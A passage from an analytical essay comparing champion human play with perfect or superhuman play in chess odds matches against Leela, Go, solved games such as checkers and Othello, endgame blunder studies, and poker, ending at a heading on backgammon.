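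The next improvement was to the search. Leela explores possible continuations and gives more visits to moves that have turned out well for the side making them. As the search grows, the imagined opponent stops blundering, and the engine abandons its best traps. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) prevents this by freezing the proportions in which the imagined opponent chooses its replies after a set number of visits, while the engine's own moves still get the full search. If the limit is ten visits, and seven went to the right defence and three to a blunder, the imagined opponent blunders 30 per cent of the time from then on, even if further search clearly shows the move to be wrong.

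Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4 | 36.8 |
| 800 | 35.3 | 57.8 |
| 20,000 | 25.4 | 81.7 |

With ordinary search, extra computation eventually made the bot worse, so its operators had limited it to 800 positions a move at queen odds. The new method fixed this and raised the bot's online rating against humans by about 150 points.

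These bots resemble the player in the discussion of perfect chess who makes losing moves because a particular opponent won't refute them. But some of their method is sound against any opponent. In Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), a forum contributor suggested that such trickery would probably work less well against other engines. Kaufman replied that the side with less material should avoid equal trades whoever the opponent is, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

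### Results against strong players

The main results since then are below, with Leela's score first. "Queen for knight" means Leela starts without its queen and the human without one knight.

| Opponent | Date | Handicap | Human's time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikaru Nakamura | Spring 2025 | Knight | 3 min + 2 s a move | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Summer 2025 | Rook | 3 min + 2 s a move | 9.5–4.5 |
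| 17 players in Jerusalem | November 2025 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong | March 2026 | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | 14–20 |

The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) described the first defeat of Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, as a demolition. LeelaKnightOdds's 14–2 score corresponds to a rating lead of 338 points, even though it started from a position that a perfect opponent would always win. Nakamura still did much better than his peers, according to Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version, without winning any.

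Nakamura expected the extra rook to make more difference than it did, especially since he also had White in eight of the fourteen games. The usual piece values are misleading here because they describe endgames. Kaufman now puts knight odds at about 3, rook odds at 4 and queen odds at 8, measured from the starting position with the pawn in front of the king's bishop counted as 1.

In the queen-for-knight contest, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games (games of a few minutes each). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, after which Kaufman gave the players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Xiong, who had a losing record on his first day, won 20–14, and the next best player, Felix Xie, lost 32–25. The bot had no network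 for this handicap, so it used one trained for rook odds. Wins against it took more than 70 moves on average.

Kaufman opened a second challenge on 21 March 2026, in which Leela starts without either knight and the players have three minutes with no added time. He expected only a player of about 2700 strength to win it.

### Slow games

The obvious weakness of these results is that they come from blitz games. The programmer Christopher Whittington complained that players make dumb errors at such speeds and that the games prove nothing. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, conceded that a bot's performance rating would be several hundred points lower at long time limits. He argued that a strong grandmaster at three minutes plus one second plays about as well as an ordinary 2200-rated player with half an hour. If he is right, blitz games against strong grandmasters still show how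 a bot performs against master-level play.

The Jerusalem event tested this on 29 November 2025, when 19 players met at a chess club for two rounds at the classical time limit of 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. They mostly used real boards and sent their moves over the internet, and the organisers paid prizes for wins and draws. Leela replied at blitz speed, with one home computer playing up to twelve games at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games at rook odds, against opponents whose ratings averaged 2166. That is a performance rating of 2321, slightly above the 2300 required for the FIDE Master title.

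Even with an extra rook, players had to be very accurate to beat Leela. On Lichess's accuracy scale, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's, nobody won with a score below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Few losses came from a single obvious blunder. Leela kept the position complicated until the human overlooked something or ran short of time.

Kaufman used the event to estimate the rating at which a human would break even in classical chess. He put it at about 2400 for rook odds, the level of an International Master, and about 2600 for knight odds, the level of a strong grandmaster. He added about 100 points to each for a shorter time limit of 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move.

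The rook estimate has a reasonable basis of 31 games, though chance alone could put the true performance rating anywhere from roughly 2220 to 2450, and Kaufman thought the young field was stronger than its official ratings. The knight estimate depends on far fewer games. Leela won both of its knight-odds games in Jerusalem, one against an International Master rated 2463. The other main evidence is an eight-game match in January 2025 against Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster rated 2473, who had an hour plus 30 seconds a move. Leela did poorly on the first day. Kaufman then raised its search from 20,000 to 30,000 positions a move, because Benjamin could see further than the bot's settings assumed, and Leela won the rest of the match by one game. Kaufman acknowledged that luck may have played a part.

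If the knight estimate is right, the best humans should still win slow games with an extra knight. A player rated 2800 would be 200 points above the break-even level and could expect to score about 76 per cent. The same players score almost nothing at this handicap in blitz.

Against top-50 grandmasters in blitz, Leela's performance rating at rook odds was 2909, almost 600 points higher than at classical speed in Jerusalem. Over a 60-move game, the classical players had about 24 times as long to think. So a good part of the bot's advantage in blitz comes from speed, and humans can recover that part when they have more time. They don't recover all of it, since most of the Jerusalem field failed to win even with an extra rook.

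### Biases in the online record

By December 2025 the bots had played more than a million games on Lichess, but these games are less reliable evidence than the organised matches. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* gives several reasons to think that they overstate Leela's strength. People who begin to win consistently stop playing or choose a harder setting, while those who keep losing continue to play. Many also play as fast as the bot, although they don't have to. The games are unrated, so players may resign early and start again. Nakamura also resigned some games early, and Kaufman thought he might have lost 13–3 instead of 14–2 if he had played on in bad positions.

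Practice also helps the humans. Xiong said that many earlier games against the queen-odds bot had prepared him for the challenge, and Smerdon found his strategy only after losing a game. A professional who trained for months against one bot would probably do better than these results suggest. The bots could improve too. They learned to exploit human players in general, and a version that studied one opponent's past games could target that person's weaknesses.

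For the ceiling argument, the change between 2020 and 2025 matters more than any one score. After Smerdon's match, a knight looked like a safe margin for a grandmaster. Leela's later results came mostly from better ways of exploiting human error, so there were more errors to exploit than the earlier matches had suggested. Today's break-even handicaps are also only a minimum estimate of how far skill can exceed the human level. They don't refute titotal's general point, because a large enough handicap still defeats any engine. But titotal's figures reflect Stockfish more than the limits of skill. By Kaufman's account, a human now needs to be close to International Master strength to break even with the queen-odds bot in blitz.

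### Go

Handicaps are a normal part of Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In a handicap game, the weaker player starts with two to nine stones on the board. In an even game, White usually receives about seven points for moving second, which implies that an extra move at the start is worth about fourteen. A two-stone handicap is therefore worth about 21 points, and a three-stone handicap about 35.

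Before strong programs existed, Go professionals liked to guess how many stones they would need against a god who played perfectly. They usually said two or three, perhaps four if their lives depended on the game. Programs later made it possible to partly test these guesses. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, 4–1 in level games. The following year DeepMind announced that a newer version could give the 2016 version three stones, but cautioned that a result between two related programs need not hold against people. In January 2018, Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won in 77 moves. One game cannot establish a break-even handicap, but this one suggests that two stones was too low a guess, since a perfect player would be stronger than Fine Art.

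The programs also changed how well humans play. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a Go program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and the new moves were better than before. The long plateau was therefore not the limit of what humans could do, although some of the gain may be memorised openings, since professionals now study the kind of program used to evaluate the moves.

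Superhuman programs still have blind spots. In a 2025 chess game described in The Spectator, Stockfish rated its position as practically won, but Leela gave up its queen to set up a defence that Stockfish could not break, and drew. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an otherwise weak program, trained to exploit such blind spots, that beat the superhuman Go program KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games.

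## Solved games: how far champions fell short

Leela's wins at odds prove that strong players make many mistakes, but in most chess positions nobody can prove which moves were mistakes. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play for some smaller games and for chess positions with few pieces left, so researchers can compare champions there with perfect play instead of with another player who may also be wrong.

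### Degrees of solution

To solve a game is to prove how it ends if neither player makes a mistake. The computer scientist Victor Allis distinguished three degrees of solution, which Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, define roughly as follows:

- A game is ultra-weakly solved if somebody has proved the result from the starting position, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. In Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of a board, the first player can always win, but no one has found a winning method for large boards.
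- It is weakly solved if a program can also achieve that result from the starting position against any opponent.
- It is strongly solved if a program can achieve the best possible result from every position. Noughts and crosses is strongly solved.

In the last two cases the program must use only reasonable computing resources. Without that condition chess would count as solved, because an unlimited search would find the answer.

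Connect Four is a small solved game in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. It has about 10¹⁴ positions, and researchers solved it in the late 1980s. The first player can force a win by starting in the middle column. An ultra-weak solution would show only that the first player can win, and a weak solution adds a winning reply to every defence. A strong solution also covers play after a mistake, such as starting in a corner, which lets the second player force a win.

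### How the checkers proof works

Of the games that people play in serious competition, checkers (English draughts) is the hardest with a long-standing proof of its solution. Each side starts with twelve pieces and must capture when it can. Journalists called the game solved as early as 1962, after a program by the AI pioneer Arthur Samuel won one game against a player below master strength. Three years later, the program lost all eight games against two players then contesting the world championship.

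The real proof took from 1989 to 2007. Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, combined a backward analysis from the end of the game with a forward search from the beginning. The backward part works like this:

1. Begin with positions whose result the rules determine. A player with no pieces or no legal move has lost.
2. Take all positions with two pieces on the board. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins.
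3. Repeat until no further position can be marked. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force anything.
4. Add a piece and start again. Every capture now leads to a position that the earlier rounds have already settled.

The team continued until it had computed the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, which it compressed into 237 gigabytes. Computing the positions with up to eight pieces took seven years the first time and a month when the team repeated the work in 2001.

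Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, far too many to extend the database to all 24 pieces. The forward search therefore starts from the opening and follows lines of play until they reach the database. It can skip most positions because proving that White can hold a draw requires only one good reply to each possible Black move. In the best case, the search has to examine only roughly the square root of the total number of positions.

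In the first opening in the proof, Black, who moves first, plays from square 9 to square 13. White can reply by moving from 22 to 17, and the search found that the resulting position is a draw, so Black can get no more than a draw from this opening. The search also showed that each of White's six other replies gives Black at least a draw, so the opening is a draw. The team then had to show only that none of Black's other six first moves wins.

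To decide where to look first, the program provisionally counted a position as won if it estimated that one side's advantage was large enough. It proved the result on that assumption, then raised the threshold and repeated the proof until no assumptions remained. In total, the forward search covered about 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million of the game's possible positions.

The team proved that perfect play leads to a draw, as grandmasters had believed for decades. It compared the main lines of its proof with published human analysis and found only minor errors, all in the human analysis. So the best players, working together over more than a century, had understood the main lines of the game very well.

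### Marion Tinsley and Chinook

The best checkers player was Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor in Florida who first won the world title in 1955. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, counts seven losses in the last 45 years of Tinsley's life, out of thousands of tournament, match, exhibition and casual games. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, he lost no more than one game in 285. Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992) also gives seven losses but counts from 1948. *Checkers Is Solved* gives only three between 1950 and 1991, while Schaeffer's total implies five for the same period.

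Tinsley's losses are a poor measure of how close he came to perfect play. Most of his opponents played for a draw from the start, so they seldom created complications in which he might have gone wrong. Late in his career, according to Schaeffer, he often won just enough games to secure a match or tournament and then drew the rest, sometimes without finishing a won position. Turning a win into a draw is an error by the standard of perfect play, even if it didn't affect whether he won the event.

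Chinook, the program built by Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta, was a more demanding opponent because it took risks. In one game of a 1990 exhibition match, Tinsley told Schaeffer that he would regret Chinook's tenth move. The program was searching twenty moves ahead and rated its own position as better. Tinsley won, and later said he had seen the end of the game one move after the mistake. Schaeffer estimated that Chinook would have needed to search sixty moves ahead to find the refutation.

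They played for the world title in London in August 1992. Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33, though one of his wins was a forfeit in a drawn position. The Spectator (1992) wrote that he lost the eighth game because of his tenth move, which looked harmless but which he regretted almost immediately. In the second game of the 1994 rematch, he made an early mistake and then found the only line that saved the draw. The rematch stopped after six games, all drawn, when Tinsley withdrew because of illness. Doctors diagnosed cancer a week later.

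Tinsley and Chinook played 67 games in five events, including two American championships and the 1990 exhibition. Tinsley won five, lost two and drew sixty. He therefore lost 3 per cent of the games, about ten times his usual rate. Because he lost only two games, his true rate of loss against Chinook could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

These figures give a rough estimate of how far he was from perfect play. A player who loses 3 per cent of his games against a perfect opponent and draws the rest scores 48.5 per cent, which puts him only about 10 Elo points below the opponent. If he loses 10 per cent, the gap is 35 points. In chess, Carlsen at his peak was about 600 points below even the bottom of Regan's range for perfect play.

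The estimate for Tinsley is probably too low, because Chinook was imperfect and must have missed some chances. Players have since checked individual games with better tools. The Checker Maven describes a game between Tinsley and Walter Hellman that Ed Gilbert re-examined with a ten-piece database. The database showed that a position the published notes had relied on was a draw, and that Hellman's losing move came later. Such corrections show that contemporaries misjudged some positions in Tinsley's games, but estimating his error rate would require checking a large sample of his moves, including those from drawn games.

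By the mid-1990s the checkers program Chinook was the strongest player, but its lead over the best humans was smaller than that of chess engines over grandmasters. The American Checker Federation rated it 2712, 80 points above the best living human, which implies an expected score of about 61 per cent against that player. Schaeffer and Lake report that it had lost only one of its last 242 games against top players.

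### Winning drawn positions

As in chess, perfect play in checkers leaves a choice among drawing moves. Schaeffer and Lake therefore add a fourth degree of solution to Allis's three. A game is ultra-strongly solved if it is strongly solved and a method also exists for improving the chance of beating the theoretical result against an opponent who makes mistakes. The weak solution of checkers guarantees at least a draw, but its proof tree does not always show how to win after the opponent makes a mistake.

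To choose between positions that its database gave as drawn, Chinook switched the database off and ran an ordinary search to see how difficult each position looked. It preferred draws in which the opponent appeared to be in trouble. In April 1994 it played twelve games against Derek Oldbury, who had become the official world champion after Tinsley resigned the title, and won three without a loss. Chinook had announced a draw in each of the three games it won, but Oldbury failed to find the moves he needed to draw.

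The same thing happens in Nine Men's Morris, a board game with nine pieces a side. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program that heads for draws that are hard for its opponent to hold. In the standard game, the opponent almost always went wrong before reaching the type of position the program was aiming for, so the program won. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, Grace treats the 2007 checkers proof as the end of progress, but notes that programs could still get better at beating weaker players.

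A champion's measured shortfall therefore depends on which kind of perfect player the opponent is. Tinsley would probably have rarely lost to one that only avoided mistakes. Oldbury, a weaker player than Tinsley, lost a quarter of his games to a program that searched crudely for hard draws. Tinsley is not known to have faced a perfect opponent of this type.

### Othello

In Othello, two players fill a board of 64 squares with discs, turning over each other's discs, and the player with more discs at the end wins. In 1997 the program Logistello won all six games of a match against the world champion, Takeshi Murakami. Six games are a small sample, since a player with an expected score of 39 per cent would lose six in a row about one time in twenty, assuming no draws. The result alone therefore shows only that Murakami was not close to Logistello's level. But it contrasts sharply with Tinsley's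 sixty draws in 67 games.

In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) reports a computer proof that perfect play in Othello also leads to a draw, and gives a complete game in which neither side errs. If the opponent departs from that game at any point, his software can guarantee at least a draw, which makes this a weak solution.

Othello has about 10²⁸ positions, 20 million times as many as checkers. Takizawa announced the result in a preprint. No person could check such a proof by hand, so confidence in it has to come from checks on the software and from other people repeating the calculation.

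If the result is right, the two games differ in how much error a player can make and still draw. A checkers player who falls slightly behind can usually still draw. A drawn game of Othello normally ends 32–32, and a player who finishes one disc short of that loses. Small inaccuracies that would not affect the result in checkers therefore decide games of Othello. A game's theoretical result is a poor guide to how far its champions are from perfection, since a champion may draw for decades in one theoretically drawn game and lose every game in another.

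### Queen against rook

Chess as a whole is unsolved, but computers have solved all its endings with few pieces by working backward, as in checkers. The result is a tablebase, which lists the outcome of perfect play for every position it covers.

One of the earliest endgame databases covered king and queen against king and rook. Chess books treated this ending as a routine win for the queen. In the late 1970s the programmer Ken Thompson challenged Walter Browne, who won the United States championship six times, to win it against a computer that used the database to defend. Browne's first position was a win in 31 moves with perfect play. The rules allowed him 50, but he failed. The computer had often moved its rook away from its king, which the books advised against. Browne studied the ending, tried again from another position that was also a win in 31 moves, and captured the rook on his fiftieth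 move.

With four pieces and either side moving first, this ending has at most 34 million positions, far fewer than checkers. It is hard for people because the shortest win follows no simple plan. Many moves that look like progress lose time, and the player can't tell when this happens. Browne improved quickly once he had seen perfect defence, so he had fallen short partly because he had never faced it before.

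### Measuring blunders with tablebases

Tablebases also make it possible to count errors in ordinary games. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) extracted every position with six or fewer pieces from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games between top players. They excluded positions already lost for the player to move. This left 880,000 decisions by top players and 24.6 million amateur decisions, many of them from games with only three minutes per player.

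A blunder is any move that worsens the player's theoretical result. The study measures the danger of a position by its blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If only one of a player's ten legal moves preserves the result, the blunder potential is 0.9, and a player choosing at random would blunder nine times in ten.

Real players do much better than chance. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the data fairly well. Suppose that a player is c times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder. If the blunder potential is β, the chance of a blunder is

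β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit was a c of about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. Putting these values into the formula gives approximate blunder rates:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 21% | 3.8% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 8.3% |

Top players are therefore close to perfect in safe positions, but still blunder about one time in twelve when nine out of ten possible moves are blunders. The difference between the columns reflects time pressure as well as skill, since most of the amateur games were extremely fast.

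#### Skill, time and difficulty

The difficulty of the position mattered more than the player's rating. Among amateurs, adding 0.2 to the blunder potential raised the error rate by more than a drop of 600 rating points did. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did in positions with a potential of 0.3.

Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to predict blunders, using a sample in which half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The program was right 73 per cent of the time when given only the blunder potential, and 75 per cent when given more detail about the position, including the choices the opponent would face next. It was right 55 per cent of the time when given only the players' ratings, and 53 per cent when given only the time left on the clock. Neither improved the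 prediction once the program had the features of the position.

Positions range from harmless to treacherous, so they explain most of the variation between single moves. Skill still matters because it affects every move of the game. At the rates in the table, a top player would make 20 decisions in a row, each with a blunder potential of 0.5, without a blunder 82 per cent of the time, and an amateur would do so 28 per cent of the time. When the researchers compared players in exactly the same position, ratings predicted blunders with 62 per cent accuracy.

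In the three-minute games, the blunder rate was almost flat when players had more than about ten seconds left, but rose steeply as the clock ran out. Stronger players gained more from extra time than weaker ones. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, presumably because they thought longest about positions they did not understand.

In a few common positions, stronger amateurs made more mistakes than weaker ones. In every example, the player had a forced win and risked nothing worse than a draw, so the stronger players were not gambling. They may have learned a rule of thumb that fails in those positions, although the study does not test this.

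People are also only moderately good at recognising where others will err. In an online quiz, 720 chess players saw pairs of positions and had to pick the one in which White had blundered. They were right 69 per cent of the time, while the prediction program scored 79 per cent on the same kind of question. Leela's handicap matches show how much an opponent can gain by anticipating human errors.

Because the study ignores the 50-move limit, it does not count a move that keeps the win but delays it by ten moves as a blunder. Browne could have played his whole first attempt without a blunder by this definition and still failed to win. The measured error rates are therefore minimum estimates of how far players are from the best play in long endings.

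Checkers contains such endings too. Researchers have found a ten-piece position in which forcing a win takes 279 moves, counting both players'. Tinsley's extraordinary judgement came from decades of study and covered the positions that arise when people play well. He rarely made mistakes in those positions, and when he lost a game, he knew where to look for them. He could not have learned in the same way from a win that takes 140 of his own moves, most of them without visible progress. A champion may therefore be almost perfect in a game's usual positions but far from perfect in others.

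### Which games people have solved

Solved games are not a random sample of difficult tasks. They are mostly the ones that are small enough for a computer to finish:

| Game | Possible positions | Result of perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Men's Morris | 10¹¹ | Draw |
| Connect Four | 10¹⁴ | First player wins |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | Draw |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | Draw, according to Takizawa |
| Chess | 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ | Unknown |

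How hard a game is to solve depends on more than its size. Schaeffer and Lake describe a game on a Go board in which players take turns filling empty squares, and the first to fill 181 of the 361 wins. It has around 10¹⁷⁰ positions, but a child can see who wins. Gardner's minichess, played on a five-by-five board, is comparable to checkers in size and in the difficulty of its decisions. Yet *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) gives a proof that the game is a draw, and the proof is short enough for a person to check in full. The game's rules lead to quick promotions and checkmates, which let the proof discard most lines early.

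This selection probably makes humans look better than they would in a random sample of games, because a game with fewer positions, or with positions that follow simple rules, leaves less for a person to learn. Tinsley's near-perfection is therefore weak evidence that champions are near perfect at chess or Go, where the handicap matches suggest they are not. Champions' failures in solved games are better evidence about larger games. If a United States champion could not reliably win an ending with four pieces on the board, we have little reason to think experts play a larger game near-optimally just because they rarely lose to one another.

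## Poker, backgammon and sport: skill under luck

Chess and checkers involve no dice or hidden cards, so a player who keeps losing is almost certainly the weaker one. In poker, backgammon and many sports, the weaker side often wins. Luck therefore limits even a perfect player's chance of winning a single contest. It also makes skill hard to measure, which people can mistake for evidence that players have little left to learn.

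### How many trials an edge needs

An edge is the average gain per trial that comes from greater skill. Call it μ, and suppose that luck makes the results of single trials vary with a standard deviation of σ. After n independent trials the expected gain is nμ, while the typical effect of luck on the total is σ√n. The gain grows faster than the luck, so repetition eventually shows who is better. The expected gain is z times the typical effect of luck when

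n = (zσ/μ)²

A poker player might win an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 90. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that serves as the unit of stakes.) The player's expected winnings are two standard deviations above zero after (2 × 90/5)², or 1,296, blocks of 100 hands. That is about 130,000 hands, more than two years of full-time work at a casino table that deals 30 hands an hour. The player's chance of being behind is still 29 per cent after 10,000 hands and falls to about 2 per cent after 130,000.

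Estimates of how long skill takes to show vary enormously because the formula squares both z and the edge. *Measuring skill and chance in games* (Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, 2020) cites simulations in which about 1,500 hands were enough for a player in the top 1 per cent to have a 75 per cent probability of outperforming one in the bottom 1 per cent. The skill gap between those players is huge, and a 75 per cent probability corresponds to a z of only 0.67.

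### The 2010 World Series of Poker

The World Series of Poker is an annual set of tournaments in Las Vegas. Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, used complete lists of entrants for all 57 tournaments in 2010. They classed 720 of the 32,496 players as highly skilled, using only rankings and results from before the series began. Those players earned an average return of 30.5 per cent on their entry fees, while the other players lost an average of 15.6 per cent. The organisers kept about 7.5 per cent of the fees, so a group of average skill would have lost that much.

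Highly skilled players earn much larger returns than others but seem to play only modestly better. Levitt and Miles could compare two players in the same tournament only if at least one of them won money. In those pairs, the highly skilled player finished ahead 54.9 per cent of the time. In Major League Baseball, teams that had reached the previous season's playoffs won 55.7 per cent of their games against teams that had not. A small advantage produces a large return in poker tournaments because about 90 per cent of entrants get nothing and the last few survivors take most of the money. The skilled players were 12 per cent more likely than average to win any money and 19 per cent more likely to reach the final table.

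Even with so many entrants, a few big prizes strongly affected the result. Without the Main Event, the largest tournament, the skilled players' return falls from 30.5 to 9.8 per cent. One victory in a large field is weak evidence of ability, since the 311 entrants who had won a World Series event in an earlier year lost 14.3 per cent, hardly better than the players with no sign of special skill.

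### A scale from coin flips to chess

Duersch and colleagues wanted a measure of skill that courts could use, since many countries regulate games of chance more strictly than games of skill. They calculated Elo ratings for the players of each game, setting how quickly ratings change to the value that best predicted results. Their measure is the standard deviation of those ratings, which is larger in games where skill matters more. In a game of pure chance, past results do not predict future ones, so all players end up with nearly the same rating.

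The benchmark is a set of 4.25 million chess games with half of the results replaced by coin flips, keeping the usual share of draws. This reduced the standard deviation from 172 to 45. The table gives the standard deviation for other games, counting only people who had played at least 25 times.

| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Expected score of a player one standard deviation better | Contests needed for that player to lead with 75% probability |
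|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 | 83.3% | 1 |
| Tennis | 219 | 77.9% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 72.9% | 3 |
| Chess with half the results random | 45 | 56.4% | 27 |
| Skat (a German card game) | 29 | 54.2% | 65 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 53.6% | 89 |
| Two-player poker | 23 | 53.3% | 105 |

A poker contest here is a whole online tournament with a $3.50 entry fee. By this measure, poker involves about as much skill as chess would if coin flips decided three out of four games. *Skat and Poker* (Heidelberg University, 2020) explains that German courts treat poker as a game of chance and skat as a game of skill, but both games fall below the halfway mark on this measure.

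Yet professional poker players exist, and Duersch and colleagues give two reasons. Professionals play a great many games, often several at once. They also look for weak opponents, sometimes buying statistics to find them, and so can increase their edge without playing any better. The average rating difference between opponents was 1.32 standard deviations in two-player poker, compared with 0.66 in chess.

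The scale depends on who happens to play. The Go results come from a website open to anyone and the tennis results from men's professional tournaments, so their order in the table may reflect the players as much as the games. *Ludometrics* (2018) describes another measure with the same property. It is the length of the longest line of players in which each beats the next at least 60 per cent of the time. Chess might give a line of 10 to 15 players and the dice game Yahtzee one of two or three. Neither method measures headroom, because both only compare existing players with each other. The length of a line of human chess players doesn't show how many places an engine could add at the top.

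### A poker game with a known optimum

Researchers can compare players with nearly perfect play in one form of poker, heads-up limit hold'em, which has two players and fixed bet sizes. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) describe the program Cepheus, which they first announced in 2015. The game has fewer positions than checkers but is harder to solve, because players cannot see their opponent's cards and have to choose between actions at random, in the right proportions.

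Cepheus learned by playing against itself. At each decision, it kept a running total of its regret for each action, which is how much more it would have won by always choosing that action there. It then chose actions in proportion to their positive regret. After 1,579 rounds, which took 200 computers 68.5 days, it was close to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

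An opponent who knew Cepheus's strategy completely and exploited it without error would win an average of about 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands. If this opponent played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, luck would still leave them behind one time in twenty after 61 million hands. The game is "essentially" solved in the sense that a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish Cepheus from a perfect player.

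The team then matched Cepheus against older programs and calculated how much each would lose to the opponent best able to exploit it. Losses are in big blinds per 100 hands:

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to the best possible exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 2.6 | 27.6 |
| Polaris 2008 | 2.2 | 23.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 1.9 | 44.1 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 0.8 | 10.6 |

A player who folded every hand would lose 75. All four programs therefore look nearly perfect when they play Cepheus, but an opponent who knew their weaknesses could win at least ten times as much from them as Cepheus does. Like the perfect chess player who sets no traps, Cepheus avoids mistakes but does not try to exploit its opponents' weaknesses. Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than its predecessors did, although it was much easier to exploit.

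Polaris narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007 and narrowly won one in 2008, so they were about level. If the professionals would do about as well as Polaris against Cepheus, they would lose about 2 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals commonly aim to win 5 per 100 hands from a weaker opponent, so by this standard the best humans were fairly close to optimal play. This rough estimate assumes that results carry over from one opponent to another, and it leaves out how much a specialised opponent could have won from the professionals. The players would not easily have noticed the loss, because with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds per hand, it takes roughly 200,000 hands to detect an edge of 2.2 per 100.

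Amateurs are much further from optimal play. Visitors to a website played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus. Some players would have had the best records partly through luck, so Bowling and colleagues ranked 821 regular visitors on half of their hands and measured their losses on the other half. The top fifth lost 8.7 big blinds per 100 hands and the bottom fifth lost 22.5.

### Programs against professionals at no-limit

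No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all their chips, which makes the game far larger and the results more variable. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) note in *AIVAT* that professionals consider this margin huge, yet it was only on the edge of statistical significance. That implies a standard deviation of about 130 big blinds per 100 hands.

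In 2017 another program, Libratus, beat four professionals in a 20-day match with a prize pool of $200,000, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). Its developers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, reported a margin of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. If the standard deviation was again about 130, luck alone would typically shift the average over that many hands by 3.8, and the margin was almost four times that.

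Libratus's edge over specialists in the game was nearly three times what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. An opponent that exploited the specialists as fully as possible would have had at least as large an edge. An equilibrium strategy might have won more or less than Libratus did, because it guarantees only that a player will not lose on average and does not fully exploit an opponent's mistakes. Before the match, professionals had measured themselves mainly against one another, and those results did not show how much a stronger player could win from them.

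#### Removing luck from the score

Few professionals will play 100,000 hands for an experiment, so researchers have found ways to subtract luck from the result. The most widely used, AIVAT, corrects for it in two ways:

- Whenever the dealer turns a card or the program acts, AIVAT estimates what the game was worth on average before the event and what it is worth afterwards, then removes the difference from the score. A player who receives a pair of aces, for example, has points deducted for good fortune.
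- The opponent cannot see the program's cards and would have acted identically whatever they were. Since the researchers know the program's strategy, they can average its result over all the cards with which it might have played the hand in the same way.

The corrections average zero even if the estimates of value are poor, so they do not favour either side. Better estimates remove more of the luck. Burch and colleagues cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten, which would bring the 130,000 hands in the earlier example below 13,000. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, reports a roughly thirtyfold reduction, so 5,000 hands with the correction are as informative as 150,000 without it.

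Evaluating Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, depended on this method. In 2019 its developers reported that it had won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, with one copy of the program playing five human professionals. With a standard deviation of 90, luck would typically have shifted the uncorrected average by 9, almost twice the edge. The correction reduced that uncertainty to about 2.5. The result is therefore good evidence that Pluribus was better than its opponents, but the data fit an edge anywhere from close to zero to nearly 10.

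### Error rates in backgammon

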